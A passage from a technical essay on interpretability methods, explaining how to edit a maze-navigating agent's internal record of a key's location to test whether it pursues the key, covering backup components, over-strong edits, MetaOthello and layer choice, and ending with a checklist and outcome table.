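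The edit also has to continue at every step until the agent passes the fork. Wang and Veitch likewise applied their edits at every token while the language model wrote its answer. Researchers should also edit any memory that feeds the working record, including the attention keys and values that a transformer stores from earlier tokens.

Reapplying the edit for too long creates another problem. If the agent reaches the end of the right corridor and sees no key, but "key on the right" is still being written into its network at every step, it may wander or search indefinitely. In that case, its turn at the fork is better evidence of whether the edit held than where it ends up.

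### Editing every position at one layer

The whole-layer edit that Li and colleagues proposed would change the key's location at every position at once. It would leave no unedited route, so it should not need repeating. It would work only if the researcher edits the residual stream after the layer has added its output, because an earlier edit can leave a connection that carries the original state around the edit.

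In one version of the experiment, researchers could copy the activations at every position from a maze with the key on the right and insert them all into the original run. This is easy to do, but they would learn almost nothing from it. Every later layer would compute exactly what it computed in the other maze, so the agent would do exactly what it does there and F would always be 1. The result would be the same whichever record the agent uses, because the edit replaces all of them.

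A useful edit has to change the key's location at every position and leave everything else intact. Researchers could train a probe at each position and clamp its reading to "right" without changing the rest of the activation. If a probe misses the location at some position, the network may still get the old location from there. The result therefore depends on reading the location back after the edit, preferably with probes trained to draw on every copy.

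This also helps explain the null results from GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing every position at one layer would have reproduced the other grid's move, so some position outside the edited set probably still carried the original information.

### Holding or removing the components that respond

Instead of overwriting the state again, researchers can stop later components from counteracting the edit. If the edit makes the agent represent the key as being on the right, they run the agent in a maze where the key really is on the right, record those components' outputs, and hold the components at the recorded values during the edited run. Which values to use depends on what each component does.

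The table uses the earlier invented example of an edited record, a counterweight and unedited copies. When the key is actually on the right, all three contributions have the opposite sign.

| What the researcher does | Record | Counterweight | Copies | Lead for "left" | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −1.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Swaps the record | −4 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Swaps the record, holds the counterweight at its original value | −4 | −1.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.73 |
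| Swaps the record, holds the copies at their values for a key on the right | −4 | 1.5 | −3 | −5.5 | 1.00 |
| Only holds the copies at their values for a key on the right | 4 | −1.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.55 |

Holding the counterweight at its original value turns the agent, but it creates a combination that no real maze produces, because the counterweight still opposes "left" after the signal for "left" has gone. Taking the copies' values from a real maze avoids this. But holding the copies turns the agent even without swapping the record, so researchers need a run with the components held and no edit to measure what the edit adds. Holding every later component would just replay the other maze.

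Gong and colleagues held backups at their original outputs. This is a good way to measure repair, because it keeps a backup as inactive as it was in the normal run. It would be the wrong way to deal with a surviving copy, because the copy would still represent the key as being on the left.

Removing known backups along with the main component is simpler, but it misses any backup that isn't on the list. In the name task, about half of the model's preference for the right name remained after both were removed. When Gong and colleagues expanded the known circuit with the heads their own method found, its incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so the circuit was still missing something.

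Removing many components may also damage the agent's ability to navigate. Researchers can check this by having the agent walk to an object whose location they did not edit. They should leave in place any backup that reads the edited record.

### When an edit dictates the action

The closer an edit is to the output, the less it has to do with what the agent believes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, describe a method that needs no probe. To change a subject from singular to plural in a sentence about a key on a table, it adjusts the activations to raise the score of "are" and lower the score of "is". At the last layer, this means adding a multiple of one vector:

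d = w(are) − w(is)

Here w is the set of weights that the unembedding uses to score each word. If the method takes K steps of size α, the score of "are" minus the score of "is" rises by K · α · ‖d‖², whatever the activations were before.

Khorasani and colleagues see it as an advantage that the edit follows the model's own way of making predictions, and report that it changes the intended property more reliably than earlier methods. Following the model's way of making predictions is a drawback in a test of goals, however. In the maze, d would be the weights for "right" minus the weights for "left". If "left" leads by 3 and each step raises the score of "right" by 1 relative to "left", four steps put "right" ahead in any agent, even one that has never represented a key.

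If an agent turns right after a strong edit, that is poor evidence that it pursues the key, because agents with other goals often turn right too. Suppose the edit makes 95% of agents that pursue the key turn right, along with 80% of agents that do not. Seeing an agent turn right would then raise the probability that it pursues the key from 50% to only 54%.

Strong edits can give misleading results in earlier layers too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may damage other representations, which makes it hard to tell whether the intended edit caused a change in behavior. Canby and colleagues found the same trade-off in BERT, where raising the strength far enough always reduced selectivity. They also found that more complete edits changed BERT's choice of verb more, but they measured this only at the last layer, where changing the subject's number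 is hard to distinguish from simply promoting a different verb.

To tell whether an edit changed an agent's belief or only forced a movement, researchers can use mazes whose corridors double back, so that the right corridor leads to the left side and the left corridor to the right. When the key is on the left, an agent that pursues it starts by going right. If an edit makes the agent believe the key is on the right, it should start by going left. An edit that only pushes the agent to move right would leave it going right. Researchers must first confirm that the agent can solve these mazes with a real key.

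### MetaOthello and edits at every layer

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, extended the Othello experiments to networks that learn two games at once. All the games use an 8 × 8 board:

- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip has the same rule for legal moves, but only the two outermost trapped discs flip.
- DelFlank starts from a different position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
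- Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the tiles scrambled.

The networks had eight layers, like Othello-GPT. Each single-game network trained on 20 million games, and each mixed network on 20 million from each of two games. The researchers trained a linear probe for each game's board and tested whether they could use one game's probe to edit the board representation for the other.

To flip or erase a disc, Chawla and colleagues added 5 times the probe's direction for the new state at all eight layers. Edits to the other games' boards worked nearly as well with the probe trained on Classic as with the probes trained on those games. They conclude that the networks use one shared representation of the board.

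They also warn that editing every layer may be too strong an intervention. They had not fully tuned the strength, and they left it to later work to study single-layer edits and possible compensation by the network. An excessive push can hide differences between the two probes they compare. The directions for Classic and DelFlank had an average similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means identical. A push of 5 along one therefore moves the activations by about 3.4 along the other. If a push of 2 were enough to flip a disc, both edits would succeed equally well. Repeating the comparison at lower strengths would show whether the probes are interchangeable.

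Other results make a shared representation more plausible. After a rotation aligned the two sets of directions, similarity for DelFlank rose above 0.90 in most layers, compared with about 0.68 for random directions. For Iago, similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.98.

The Iago network also shows how an edit at the last layer differs from an earlier one. Chawla and colleagues gave it moves written in Classic's tokens, then used a single rotation to convert the activations to their Iago form. When they applied the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted Iago moves almost perfectly. When they applied it at layer 8, the last, the predictions were good at the start of a game and then got worse. They explain that a change at the last layer mostly relabels the output, because no later layers process it.

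Another experiment shows why a change in behavior needs a read-back check as well. Many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers pushed the network at layer 5 toward treating such an opening as NoMidFlip. It then favored moves that fit NoMidFlip, but the NoMidFlip board that probes read at later layers barely changed, even on tiles where the two games' boards differ. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that the edit had rewritten the board.

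In the network trained on Classic and DelFlank, the same kind of edit had almost no effect at layer 5 but worked at layers 2 and 3, where it changed the network's representation of the board. After an edit at layer 2, the accuracy of a probe reading the DelFlank board at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%.

The researchers also traced the choice between Classic and NoMidFlip to a few components in layers 4 and 5, including one attention head. They looked at moves that were legal in only one of the two games and measured the share of probability the network gave to Classic's moves. Pushing all these components in one direction raised that share from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 0.01. Applying the same procedure to the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect. A matched control like this gives better evidence that an edit is specific than a comparison with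 no edit.

### Choosing where to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact is best edited where it is easiest to find, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, already knew. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original activations around one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they used the ROME method to rewrite the weights of one MLP so that the model gave a false answer.

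The location of a fact barely predicted where editing it would work. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between location and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8%. This may be partly because there was little left to explain, since average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But in four other versions of the task, with four editing methods, location still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

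Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one of them can outweigh what the others contribute. Their edits changed the weights permanently, unlike an edit to activations during a run, so the figures may not apply to world models.

Wang and Veitch later found that an edit can succeed in parts of a model that have no special connection to the behavior. In a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads, they chose the 16 heads from which probes could best tell true answers from false ones. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen 16, and about as well as retraining a much larger part of the model.

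They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched that result, though probes could not read truthfulness well from any of the five heads. So a successful edit does not show that the edited place normally holds the information. These edits were trained for their effect on the model's answers, which is a form of over-intervention.

In the maze, researchers should choose the edit's layer and strength by reading the state back and watching the camera, not by tuning the edit until the agent turns right. They should settle both before looking at the turn. They should also try several layers, because the best layer for reading is often a poor one for editing.

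### A procedure for the maze

The checks and remedies fit together in this order:

1. Move the real key from left to right in many mazes. Record every action's probability and the direction of the camera.
2. Train one set of probes for editing and another for reading back, on separate mazes. The key should be on each side equally often, whatever the rest of the maze looks like.
3. Choose a layer and strength with the reading probes and the camera. Keep the edited activations within the range that real mazes produce.
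4. Apply the edit in new mazes. Read the key's location at later layers, at unedited positions and at each step until the agent turns.
5. If "left" returns, clamp the record at later layers and steps, extend the edit to every position and the agent's memory, or hold the components that restore it. Repeat the checks after each change.
6. Run random edits of the same size, and test the edit in the mazes whose corridors double back.
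7. Compare the change in the agent's preference with the effect of moving the real key.

The table lists the main outcomes for an edit from "left" to "right". The second column gives the probes' reading just before the turn, and the third gives the direction of the camera.

| Turn when the real key moves | Read-back | Camera | Turn after the edit | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
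| Changes | Left | Left | Left | The edit did not hold. The result says nothing about the goal. |
| Changes | Right | Left | Left | The edit probably changed a record that the network does not use. |
| Changes | Right | Right | Left | The turn probably depends on another copy, or on something else that moves with the key. |
| Does not change | Right | Right | Left | The key's location probably does not control the turn in these mazes. |
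| Changes | Right | Right | Right, and left where the corridors double back | The turn depends on the recorded location, as it would in an agent that pursues the key. |
| Either | Either | Either | Right, even where the corridors double back | The edit promotes a movement. The result says little about the goal. |

Only the fourth outcome is a null result that counts against the goal, and only for mazes like those in the test. How much it counts depends on how often the edit survives, as in the earlier probability example. The share of mazes in which the edit passes both the read-back and camera checks is a rough estimate of how often it survives. This estimate will be too high if the turn depends on a copy that neither check covers.
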